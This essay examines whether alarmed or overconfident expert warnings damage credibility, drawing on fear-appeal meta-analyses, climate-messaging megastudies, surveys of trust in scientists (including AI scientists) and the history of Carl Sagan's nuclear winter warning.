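Some forecasts are never tested. If the council replaces the gates because of her warning, nobody will find out whether the old ones would have failed. Human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would survive to credit a correct forecaster, while each year without a catastrophe gives doubters another reason to call her wrong. An expert who says such a danger "will" happen, without giving a date, may never be clearly refuted but may still gradually lose credibility.

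Listeners who can't check a forecast can still see whether other experts agree with it. If the engineer writes "will" and a colleague tells the newspaper that the gates are probably fine, the public sees experts disagreeing, which Gustafson and Rice's review identifies as the most damaging kind of uncertainty. If she had written "10 to 25 per cent", the colleague could have agreed with her. Expressing certainty that most of the field doesn't share may therefore lower trust long before the forecast can be checked.

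Readers can also check the details. In the witness experiments by Tenney and colleagues, a confident mistake about one point reduced belief in the rest of the testimony. If an engineer says a dam's gates date from 1961 but the date on the dam's plaque is 1967, readers may put less trust in her ten-year forecast, which they can't test.

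## Experiments on alarm and fear

Experts must choose how frightening to sound as well as how certain. The dam engineer's plain letter describes the same danger as the one with the "wall of black water," but only the second is likely to frighten readers. Psychologists have studied the effects of that difference since the 1950s, but they have mostly studied whether frightened people do what the message recommends, and much less often what those people think of the person who frightened them.

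### What fear does in health campaigns

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into taking its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants, to compare people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by an average of 0.29 of a standard deviation. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the typical member of the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the messages had no effect.

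Frightening messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, an assurance that the remedy works or that the reader can carry it out. Messages without one did less good but did not backfire on average, although in Witte's model fear without a remedy can backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm overall. They also did not find that the most frightening messages did worse than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 of their 248 samples allowed that comparison.

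Individual experiments have found the opposite. Smalec and Klingle (2000) tested messages urging people with bulimia to seek help. Fear raised help-seeking by 1.4 standard deviations when the message added "It'll be easy, don't worry", but lowered it by 0.6 when the message added "I know it's not going to be easy for you". Each comparison involved only 22 people, so the effect sizes are unreliable, but their direction is what Witte would expect.

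Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons, many of them from the earlier review, to find out which assurance matters. They counted only effects on intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said the remedy works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling readers that they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference. That is mildly encouraging for the dam engineer, who can truthfully say that new gates would work but not that her readers could install them. In nearly all these studies, though, the remedy was something the reader could do, such as using a condom or getting a vaccine.

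The average effect also hides large differences between topics.

| Topic of the message | Average effect of fear, in standard deviations | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.55 | 16 |
| Vaccines, other diseases and weight | 0.52 | 30 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.32 | 33 |
| Smoking | 0.27 | 29 |
| Driving | 0.13 | 6 |
| Environment and society | 0.06 | 11 |

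The last row is the closest match for expert warnings about a dam, the climate or a new technology. An effect of 0.06 means that the typical frightened reader was more persuaded than about 52 per cent of the comparison group, when no effect would give 50 per cent. Eleven comparisons are not many, but the overall average comes mostly from studies of health, so it is weak support for climate alarm.

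Some psychologists doubt the health results too. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) looked only at behaviour and found an effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, which could be due to chance. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American charity, considers them ineffective.

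Neither of the two large reviews included ratings of the speaker, but the idea that frightened people turn on whoever frightened them is as old as the research. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, become aggressive towards the communicator, or avoid or play down the threat. A survey that measured credibility would probably detect the aggression. If the questions covered only flossing or smoking, the answers would show that a person had ignored the advice, but not whether she distrusted the dentist or had forgotten what he said.

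Umeh (2012), an experiment in Tannenbaum's collection, varied how credible the source was and measured how far a frightening message changed women's intentions. The effect was 0.25 when the source was credible and 0.06 when it was not. With 134 women in each comparison, chance could easily explain the gap. If the gap is real, an expert who loses credibility also loses some of the effect her alarm would have had.

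### Dire articles about the climate

A highly cited experiment that offers evidence against using alarm in climate warnings was very small. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that news of a climate catastrophe threatens some people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that they can protect this belief by doubting the news.

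The first experiment involved 97 undergraduates, according to the British Psychological Society. The Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire* says the researchers measured the students' scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world, then gave them a news article. Half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut carbon emissions. Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they strongly believed in a just world. Strong believers who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical.

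In the second experiment, 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences meant to nudge them towards seeing the world as just or unjust. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* gives "Somehow justice will always prevail" and "Often, justice will not prevail" as examples. The researchers then measured the volunteers' scepticism and concluded that both experiments supported their explanation.

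Two groups of 22 or 23 people can reliably reveal only a difference of at least about 0.8 of a standard deviation, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), a team that included both original researchers, wrote that the first studies were too small and that public opinion had since shifted, so the result needed reassessing. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), a group with some of the same members, ran five replications of three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people in all. They found limited evidence that the strategies were persuasive. The 2011 result is therefore a hypothesis worth testing, but a poor basis for telling scientists to tone down their warnings.

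Willer and colleagues describe both versions of the message as dire, one presenting the problem as solvable and the other as unsolvable. The experiment therefore did not compare alarm with calm. Even if the finding holds, it supports adding a solution to an alarming message at least as much as it supports removing the alarm.

Nobody in these experiments rated a speaker's credibility. The closest measure was faith in science's ability to solve the problem, which was higher among students who read the article with the hopeful ending. But that article described promising technology, so the students may only have been repeating what they had read.

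### Gloom in 63 countries

The largest test of climate alarm can detect small effects far better. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked behavioural scientists to propose messages and tested 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A comparison group read a literary passage. One message, in a style the researchers call "doom and gloom", described the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

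The gloomy message had different effects on the four outcomes measured. Of the 11 messages tested, it most increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media, by 12.1 per cent, with a plausible range of 9.8 to 14.6. No message did much to change belief in climate change or support for climate policies. The largest increases were 2.3 per cent for belief and 2.6 per cent for policy support, and both came from other messages.

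The fourth measure was an action that took some effort. Participants could screen pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page completed, up to eight trees. No message increased tree planting, and the gloomy one was among four that seemed to reduce it.

Participants may have planted fewer trees because they lost patience, not because they were frightened into giving up, as Witte's account would suggest. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, and the tree task always came last. When the researchers adjusted for the time each message took, some of the losses remained and five other messages increased planting. Gloom also made participants more willing to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy, but a willingness to pass on practical advice does not necessarily mean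 they were more willing to spread gloom.

The most important result for warnings is that the gloomy message seemed to reduce support for climate policies among doubters, those whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65 on a 100-point scale. It still made many of them more willing to share information. The evidence for this backfire is weaker than for the average effects, because the researchers estimated most participants' initial beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking beforehand. The backfire also concerns a minority, since average belief was 85.7 out of 100.

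Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure trust in scientists or in whoever wrote the message. A participant might have planted fewer trees or supported fewer policies because the gloomy text seemed manipulative, or because they believed all of it and despaired. A scientist trying to win that participant back would need a different approach in each case.

### Messages that persuade Americans

Two trials published in January 2026 give a better idea of how well the alternatives to alarm work. In one, Voelkel and colleagues tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected data, so they could not drop disappointing results. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and worked about equally well across party lines. None increased donations to environmental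 causes. According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the most successful message stated the scientific consensus and warned readers about attempts to fake a debate over it. Another strong message urged Americans to protect the purity of their land.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents. They measured advocacy such as joining a climate group, giving money, and writing a letter to a member of Congress, which the researchers then delivered. The most consistently effective message combined examples of successful campaigns with a statement that taking part would make readers happier, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The message is an efficacy statement about a remedy that no reader can carry out alone, so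 it is a closer model for the dam than any of the health studies.

An appeal to purity also did well in this trial, even among Republicans, and its tone was not calm. It said that Americans must fight "what is tainting our lands before it is too late" and called the damage a "blemish on our history". Other messages called climate change "the biggest global health threat of the 21st century" or reported that 57 per cent of Americans were angry about their country's inaction. Goldwert and her colleagues built each message around a different theory and did not write calm and alarmed versions of any of them. The trial shows that a message with some alarm in it can succeed, but it can't show how much the alarm contributed.

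Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, came closer to separating the effects of hope and dread. Some of their 7,624 American participants imagined a future ruined by climate change, and others imagined a good future that climate action had made possible. Exercises about the future, which also included planning an action and writing to a child, were the most effective at motivating people to act. Because that group mixed bleak and hopeful exercises, its success does not establish whether the bleak ones work. Information about how much good an action would do made people think the action mattered more but did not consistently lead them to take it.

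The main outcomes in all three trials were attitudes, intentions and actions, not trust in a speaker. Campaigners can use the results to choose between leaflets, but the trials provide little evidence about how a warning affects a scientist's reputation.

### The missing measurement

The little direct evidence on alarm and credibility comes from experiments designed to test something else. One of the six Facebook posts in Kotcher's experiment described the risks of climate change, and the fictional scientist lost no detectable credibility by writing it. Beall's policy articles, which told readers that a danger was urgent and threatened everyone, did not generally make Dr. Wilson less credible either. But neither the post nor the articles were very frightening, and both experiments could easily have missed a small loss of credibility.

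The plan for *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* reports "currently little evidence" on how to strengthen that trust. Its trial will not compare an alarmed scientist with a calm one. The plan also cites a study of 55 countries in which trust in climate scientists was the strongest predictor of people's belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. If trust produces some of that support, an alarming message that reduces trust could be shared a little more at first but lose support later. It may also be that people trust scientists because they already agree with them.

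A simple experiment could test this directly. The dam engineer would write four letters with the same facts and the same estimate of 4 to 8 per cent. One would be plain, another would describe the black water, a third would request new gates, and the last would do both. Readers would rate her competence, honesty, goodwill and bias, as well as the danger and the gates. The everyday claim predicts that each addition lowers trust. Witte's model predicts that the black water lowers trust most when she offers no remedy, and little or not at all when she does. With about 1,600 people reading each letter, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two letters. Reliably testing whether the remedy reduces the loss of trust caused by the black water would take more readers.

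### Choosing between alarm and a measured tone

Scientists have a reasonable case for sounding alarmed. A warning does no good if nobody passes it on, and a gloomy message was the best of 11 at getting people to pass information on, including many who doubted the problem. Overall, fear appeals persuade more than milder messages do, and the reviewers could not find the general backfire that critics describe. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared two messages among some of its 10,527 participants. One was the usual statement that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The two versions worked equally well, which gives scientists who think something is a crisis little reason to avoid saying so.

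One argument for a measured tone is that people who already accept a danger don't need to be frightened into believing it, while the doubters, who still need persuading, are the ones whose support for policies seemed to fall in the 63-country trial. Fear also has little effect on environmental topics, so the engineer would be risking an unknown amount of trust for a gain of perhaps 0.06 of a standard deviation. She could probably gain more by explaining, without describing black water, that new gates work and that other towns have persuaded their councils to install them. There may also be a limit to useful fear that the usual experiments miss. Bigsby and Albarracín point out that comparisons between groups find that more fear persuades more, while the few studies that follow the same person find a curved relationship.

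The second argument seems stronger for an expert who wants to change policy, and the first for an expert warning of a danger that has gone unnoticed. Neither supports the advice to sound calm about everything. A flood that destroys 3,000 homes is frightening even when an expert describes it drily, and if she softened the number to spare her readers, she would be withholding a fact rather than moderating her tone.

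Scientists' intuitions may not be a reliable guide to which messages work. In a study linked to the 63-country trial, behavioural scientists predicted the messages' effects on belief and policy support better than the public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming that no message would work.

### One message, read once

All the climate trials tested short messages that people read once, in a survey that paid or persuaded them to pay attention. In the 63-country trial, the researchers excluded the 29 per cent of finishers who had failed an attention check or a practice task. Outside a survey, most people scroll past a warning, so the trials probably understate how much alarm helps by getting a message read at all. They also don't measure the effect of opponents, who can quote a warning's most frightening sentence against its author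 for years.

The effect of repeated alarm is harder to measure. Suppose each alarming article by climate scientists lowered a reader's trust in them by 0.02 of a standard deviation. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss, and even the 63-country trial had only about 5,000 per message. Yet if the losses added up, fifty articles would lower trust by a full standard deviation, more than *Nature* lost among Trump supporters by endorsing Biden. Nobody knows whether they add up. Readers may get used to alarm and stop reacting, or each article may persuade a few more of them that the scientists mean it. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because each participant reads only one text.

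## What the public says it wants, and what scientists fear

The experiments described so far measured reactions to a single text. Surveys can't isolate the effect of one message, but respondents judge scientists on everything they have seen and heard over the years. Researchers have also used surveys to ask people directly whether they want scientists to campaign.

### What people ask for

In a 2021 study, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany, and 74 per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. The team also surveyed about 1,100 researchers, and only 59 per cent of the American researchers agreed. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who worked on the study, summarises it in Scientific American's *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy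 Debates*.

The public's support had limits. Most people did not endorse political protests by climate scientists. 62 per cent of Americans and 51 per cent of Germans wanted scientists to advocate a carbon tax, fewer than wanted them to advocate policies in general. Cologna and her colleagues also found that advocacy made people see a scientist as less objective but not less honest.

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, put similar questions to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. While 83 per cent wanted scientists to communicate about science with the public, roughly half thought scientists should actively advocate specific policies, 23 per cent disagreed and about a quarter took no side. Support for advocacy may be lower than this, because educated people were keener on scientists taking part in policymaking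 and the surveys were easier for them to take. Nearly all the surveys were online, and in some countries, such as India and Nigeria, they were only in languages that educated people are more likely to speak.

People who already trusted scientists were much more likely to want them involved, while conservatives and people on the right were less likely to. So public support for scientists speaking out comes mostly from people who already trust them.

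### Why people may not react as they say they will

Support dropped when Cologna's team mentioned a carbon tax, possibly because people who hear "specific climate policies" can imagine policies they like. A fan of solar subsidies and an opponent of all energy taxes can both say yes, and the opponent will be annoyed when the scientist turns out to want a tax.

People may also have no particular scientist in mind when they answer a survey. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Americans generally think well of science, but surveys have found them unable to name a living scientist, and they encounter scientists mostly in the news and in films. The scientist they imagine has no annoying opinions, unlike the fictional Dr. Wilson, who wanted them to have a flu shot every year.

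People can also approve of a role without believing the person who performs it. Most people think a defence lawyer should plead for her client, but they don't treat her speech as a neutral account of the crime. Someone could likewise think climate scientists ought to campaign and still discount what they say when they do.

Finally, a minority can lose trust in scientists who advocate even if most people welcome advocacy. Suppose the 23 per cent who object to advocacy trusted a scientist half a standard deviation less after she recommended a policy, and everyone else's trust stayed the same. Average trust would fall by about 0.12 of a standard deviation, which would usually be too small to detect in an experiment the size of Kotcher's.

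Surveys and experiments roughly agree on ordinary policy advice, since most people say they accept it and the experiments found little loss of credibility. Party politics is different, as a third of British voters worry that science is too driven by political causes, according to Times Higher Education's *Science too driven by political causes, third of UK voters fear*. People can hold that worry and still want scientists to advise on policy, because they may see advising a government as different from joining a political camp.

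### Trust in 2026

In the 68-country study, average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from one to five, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. This suggests that years of outspoken warnings have not badly damaged scientists' reputation. People rated scientists highest for competence (4.02), lower for integrity (3.58) and goodwill (3.55), and lowest for openness to other people's views (3.33).

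Newer surveys show falling confidence in scientists. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (January 2026) reports that 77 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, down from 87 per cent in 2020. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of people thought scientists made a valuable contribution to society, down from 89 per cent in 2019. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) cites another British survey in which the share of people who trusted science "a lot" fell from 63 per cent in 2020 to 34 per cent, although 84 per cent still had at least some trust.

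Much of this decline is a fall from a peak. Wellcome, a British health charity, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries, and *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) reports that trust had returned to its pre-pandemic level. *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?* (Seyd, 2025) found little evidence of a crisis and notes that Britons' trust in scientists to tell the truth has risen since 1997. As Pearson points out, Americans also lost confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials after 2020, and scientists' advocacy can't explain that.

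The change among Republicans is harder to dismiss. Their confidence in scientists fell from 85 per cent in 2020 to 65 per cent in 2025, while Democrats' confidence barely changed, from 91 to 90 per cent. Some of the fall may come from distrustful people joining the party, and some from politicians' attacks on scientists or anger about pandemic rules. National surveys can't separate these causes from the effect of scientists taking sides.

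Climate scientists are a better test, because so many of them have campaigned. A King's College London survey of 4,262 British adults found that 63 per cent had high trust in scientists in general and 54 per cent in climate scientists, according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026). Fewer had high trust in scientists who work for the government (42 per cent) or private companies (34 per cent), so a scientist's employer may reduce trust more than campaigning does. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) reports that the political divide in trust is wider for climate researchers than for those in any other field.

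That divide is common but not universal. *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study of 10,641 people in 26 countries. People on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left did in 22 countries, while the reverse was true in China and Indonesia. Cologna and colleagues suggest that such differences may depend on what political leaders tell their supporters, which scientists don't control.

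The King's survey also asked whether scientists care more about social and political causes than about advancing science. Among people who trusted scientists least, 40 per cent agreed, while only 10 per cent of the most trusting did. The middling group fell in between, at 25 per cent. The suspicion that scientists are campaigners may lower trust, or people who distrust scientists for other reasons may readily agree with a criticism of them. But only 5 per cent of the public had low trust. If everyone else outside the high-trust group counts as middling, about 16 per cent of the public think scientists put causes first, and about seven in eight of those people still have middling or high trust.

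*Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026), the report on that survey, concludes that trust depends less on whether people think scientists are expert than on whether scientists seem "on the side of people like them". If so, an advocate's reputation depends mostly on whose side she appears to take. An engineer who asks the council to protect 3,000 homes, for example, is on the side of the people who live in them.

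### How Americans see AI scientists

Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys in which the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans to judge three groups on the same 13 points. The table shows six of the average scores, from one to five, with higher scores more favourable. The climate figures are from November 2023 and the others from February 2025.

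| Judgement | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. These ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the distrust is probably not just a first reaction to a new technology.

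The label "AI scientists" covers people who build AI systems and people who warn about them, and some do both. Respondents may have pictured employees of technology companies, whom the public probably trusts less than university researchers. A professor who warns about AI might therefore score higher than the table suggests, or her field's reputation might lower her score.

People who have little trust in the field may still believe a warning about it. The lowest score in the table reflects a worry that AI science has unintended consequences, and people with that worry have little reason to resist an expert who shares it. They might be much more sceptical of an expert who said AI was safe.

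Views of AI scientists are less politically divided than views of climate scientists. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 of a point for AI scientists in 2025, compared with 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Early in 2026, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). An AI scientist who asks for regulation is therefore unlikely to sound partisan, though she could lose that advantage by endorsing a candidate.

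### Credibility among colleagues

More scientists are willing to campaign than have done so. In a global survey by Dablander and colleagues (2024), 29 per cent of scientists said they had engaged in advocacy on climate change and 58 per cent said they were willing to. *Out of the labs and into the streets* adds that almost half were willing to engage in civil disobedience. Scientists who worry about the climate were probably more likely to answer such a survey, so these figures may be too high for the profession as a whole.

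Scientists who studied the pandemic also wanted science to influence policy. *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* reports that only 10 per cent of those surveyed in the United States and 12 per cent in Germany were sceptical of a strong role for science in policymaking. But scientists can want governments to listen to science without wanting to campaign themselves.

Fear of colleagues may explain some of the gap between willingness and action. Messling and colleagues interviewed 27 climate scientists in the United States and 20 in Britain in 2018. Some thought advocacy would bias science or abuse a scientist's authority. Others thought scientists had a duty to defend their findings and warn the public, and some held both views.

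Many of the worries climate scientists described in interviews were about other scientists, who review their papers and decide whether to hire them. One said a senior researcher had publicly accused him and his associates of seeking fame. Some younger scientists wanted to do more advocacy but planned to wait until they had built a reputation.

The experiments on advocacy can't show whether these fears are justified, because nearly all the participants were members of the public. A scientist who campaigns might stay credible to newspaper readers and still lose a job over it. A good test would be to have reviewers assess the same paper with and without evidence that its author campaigns. The fears may be exaggerated, as scientists' fears about the public were in the survey by Alabrese and colleagues.

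Keeping quiet doesn't always protect a scientist either. One of the people Messling and colleagues interviewed said others had taken his silence as support for the opposing side. Other interviewees found that audiences still saw them as experts when they spoke as private citizens.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists who fear looking like campaigners may also play down what they know. Boykoff and Oonk (2020) write that many climate experts "self-silence", citing work by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013). In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse and her colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations. They argued that climate scientists had underestimated at least some of the main effects of warming, especially in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Overestimates were less common. They called the tendency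 to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama", and attributed it partly to the value scientists place on restraint and on keeping emotion out of their work.

The pattern could have other causes. A forecast can be too low because researchers leave out a process they don't yet understand, such as how an ice sheet breaks up. But scientists' fear for their reputations is a plausible explanation, and a small calculation shows how it would work.

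Suppose the dam engineer thinks the chance of failure is between 4 and 8 per cent, with every value in that range equally likely. Her best single estimate is 6 per cent. But if she expects her colleagues to blame her three times as much for each point she overestimates the danger as for each point she underestimates it, she would minimise her expected blame by saying 5 per cent, which has only a one in four chance of being too high.

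The more uncertain she is, the more she would understate the risk. If she thought the chance was anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, the same fear would lead her to say 5 instead of 10. Experts would therefore understate new and poorly understood dangers the most.

Agreement among colleagues wouldn't correct the error, because ten engineers with the same information and the same fear would all say 5, and the council would take that for a consensus. A resident who assumes that experts exaggerate might then cut the figure by a fifth, to 4, a third below the engineers' best estimate of 6.

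She could avoid this by giving the whole range, without necessarily losing the trust of the most sceptical. In Wellcome's research with the polling organisation More in Common, people wanted clear advice in a crisis, but those with the least trust in science valued honest explanations of limits and trade-offs.

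## The historical record: nuclear warnings and false alarms

Unlike the short texts used in the experiments, real warnings last for years and attract opponents, but they are much messier evidence. The richest case is nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land and ruin harvests worldwide.

### The nuclear winter warning

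In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that the fires of a nuclear war would darken the sky, but they did not calculate how far temperatures would fall. Five American scientists then made that calculation. The most famous was Carl Sagan, the Cornell astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes the group's main scenario, in which the United States and the Soviet Union explode 5,000 megatons of weapons and land temperatures drop to about -20°C a month later. The calculation was crude because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, and critics objected that it dealt poorly with rain, which washes smoke out of the sky.

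The paper came out in *Science* on 23 December 1983, but the public heard about it almost eight weeks earlier. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, more than 10 million Americans received the issue of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, with the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world on its cover. In that issue, Sagan (1983) argued in *Nuclear Winter* that there were vastly more weapons than any plausible deterrence required. The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished his story were "only a ghost story", according to Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*.

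Sagan soon added detailed policy advice in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* (1983), he argued for cutting the world's arsenals below the number of warheads that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at 500 to 2,000. He sensibly opened the article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than less weighty ones.

Carl Sagan's opponents attacked his motives. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), in the American libertarian magazine Reason, cast him as the "prophet of doom" in a publicity campaign for disarmament. According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the physicist Edward Teller, who advocated American nuclear strength, called him a "propagandizer". Teller argued that nobody knew enough to say whether a war would cool the planet. Some academic scientists were just as hostile. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016),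 a critic's blog post, quotes George Rathjens and Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticizing the misrepresentation of science and the loss of scientific integrity.

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter, but the government changed little. In 1985 the Pentagon reported that the possible effects on the climate only strengthened the case for its existing policy of deterrence. *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*, an admiring article from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, credits Sagan with changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned Sagan's influence to President Reagan in 1988. But Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter led either superpower to change its policy.

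Meanwhile, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a three-dimensional model in *Nuclear winter reappraised* and found much milder cooling, which commentators nicknamed "nuclear autumn". They published in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had called for arms cuts. Estimates of the cooling did not keep falling, though, and models from the early 1990s still predicted that the land would cool by an average of 10 to 20°C.

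### The Kuwait forecast and the science since

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Zimmer (1992) reports that Sagan appeared on *Nightline* and compared the likely effects with those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to "the year without a summer". He said crop failures seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia. The smoke never rose above about four miles, too low to spread around the world, and the monsoon did not fail. The soot was only about half as dark as researchers had expected, so the sun's heat did little to lift it. It also mixed with water, which probably helped rain remove it.

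Sagan had been more careful in print. Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), which Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) attributes to him, conceded that "we cannot be certain" of the cooling, but called the danger to food supplies likely enough to affect war plans. British and German teams had forecast local cooling and a normal monsoon, which is close to what happened. Richard Turco, one of Sagan's co-authors in 1983, complained that television drops the contingencies and leaves the scientist with a single prediction. Sagan listed his forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*, admitting that he "did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations".

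Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped between 1994 and 2006, then revived with studies of a smaller war between India and Pakistan. In 2007 one group found that such a war would cool the world by about 1.25°C for years. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found no nuclear winter in a similar scenario. Livermore, another weapons laboratory, later got a result in between. Much of the disagreement is about how much flammable material the cities contain, and whether the fires would be intense enough to push smoke into the stratosphere, where rain can't reach it.

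*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by Congress, found large uncertainties at every step from the number of explosions to the effect on society. The review did no modelling of its own. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than today's stockpiles would supply. According to Ross, the literature largely agrees that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagrees about how much would get there. Forty years after Sagan's warning, the mechanism he described is still plausible, but the size of the effect is still unknown. A United Nations panel plans to report in 2027.

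### Politics, publicity or error

The order of events helps separate the possible causes of the damage. Teller and *Reason* attacked Sagan years before his mistaken Kuwait forecast, so the forecast can't have provoked them. It can't explain the loss of interest in nuclear winter either, because the number of publications that Scouras and colleagues counted had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987. They mainly blame the end of the Cold War for the government's loss of interest, but the Cold War ended too late to explain the first fall in publications.

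Politics probably did most of the early damage to the credibility of nuclear winter, at least among people who favoured the arms build-up. Sagan had helped to write the arms-control passage of President Carter's farewell address, so people could easily discount a theory that supported what he already wanted. Scouras and colleagues say that some people doubted the science partly because they disliked the proposed policies, and that politicisation gave officials "a ready excuse" to ignore it. But officials already had a reason to reject the theory, whoever presented it, because if even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, much of American nuclear strategy was in trouble. If Sagan had been quieter, he might have been insulted less, but officials might still have rejected the theory.

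His opponents had interests too. Teller's laboratory, Livermore, stood to gain from more spending on weapons. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, observed that both sides presented themselves as the scientific one. Their accusations of bias are therefore weak evidence of who was right.

Publicity seems to have hurt Sagan's reputation more among scientists than with the public. Some scientists resented him for using his fame in a political cause. His co-authors attracted far less ridicule, which suggests that the finding alone doesn't explain the attacks on him. They also benefited from his fame. Three of them worked at a NASA centre whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and according to Smithsonian magazine, Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

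In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting Sagan. Envy of his fame, doubts about his research record and dislike of his politics may all have played a part. Two years later the Academy gave him a medal for public service. Crutzen, who had shared the gloomy view of the Kuwait fires, won a Nobel Prize in 1995 for his work on the ozone layer. He had a strong scientific record, and one bad forecast did not ruin his standing among his peers, but his is only one case.

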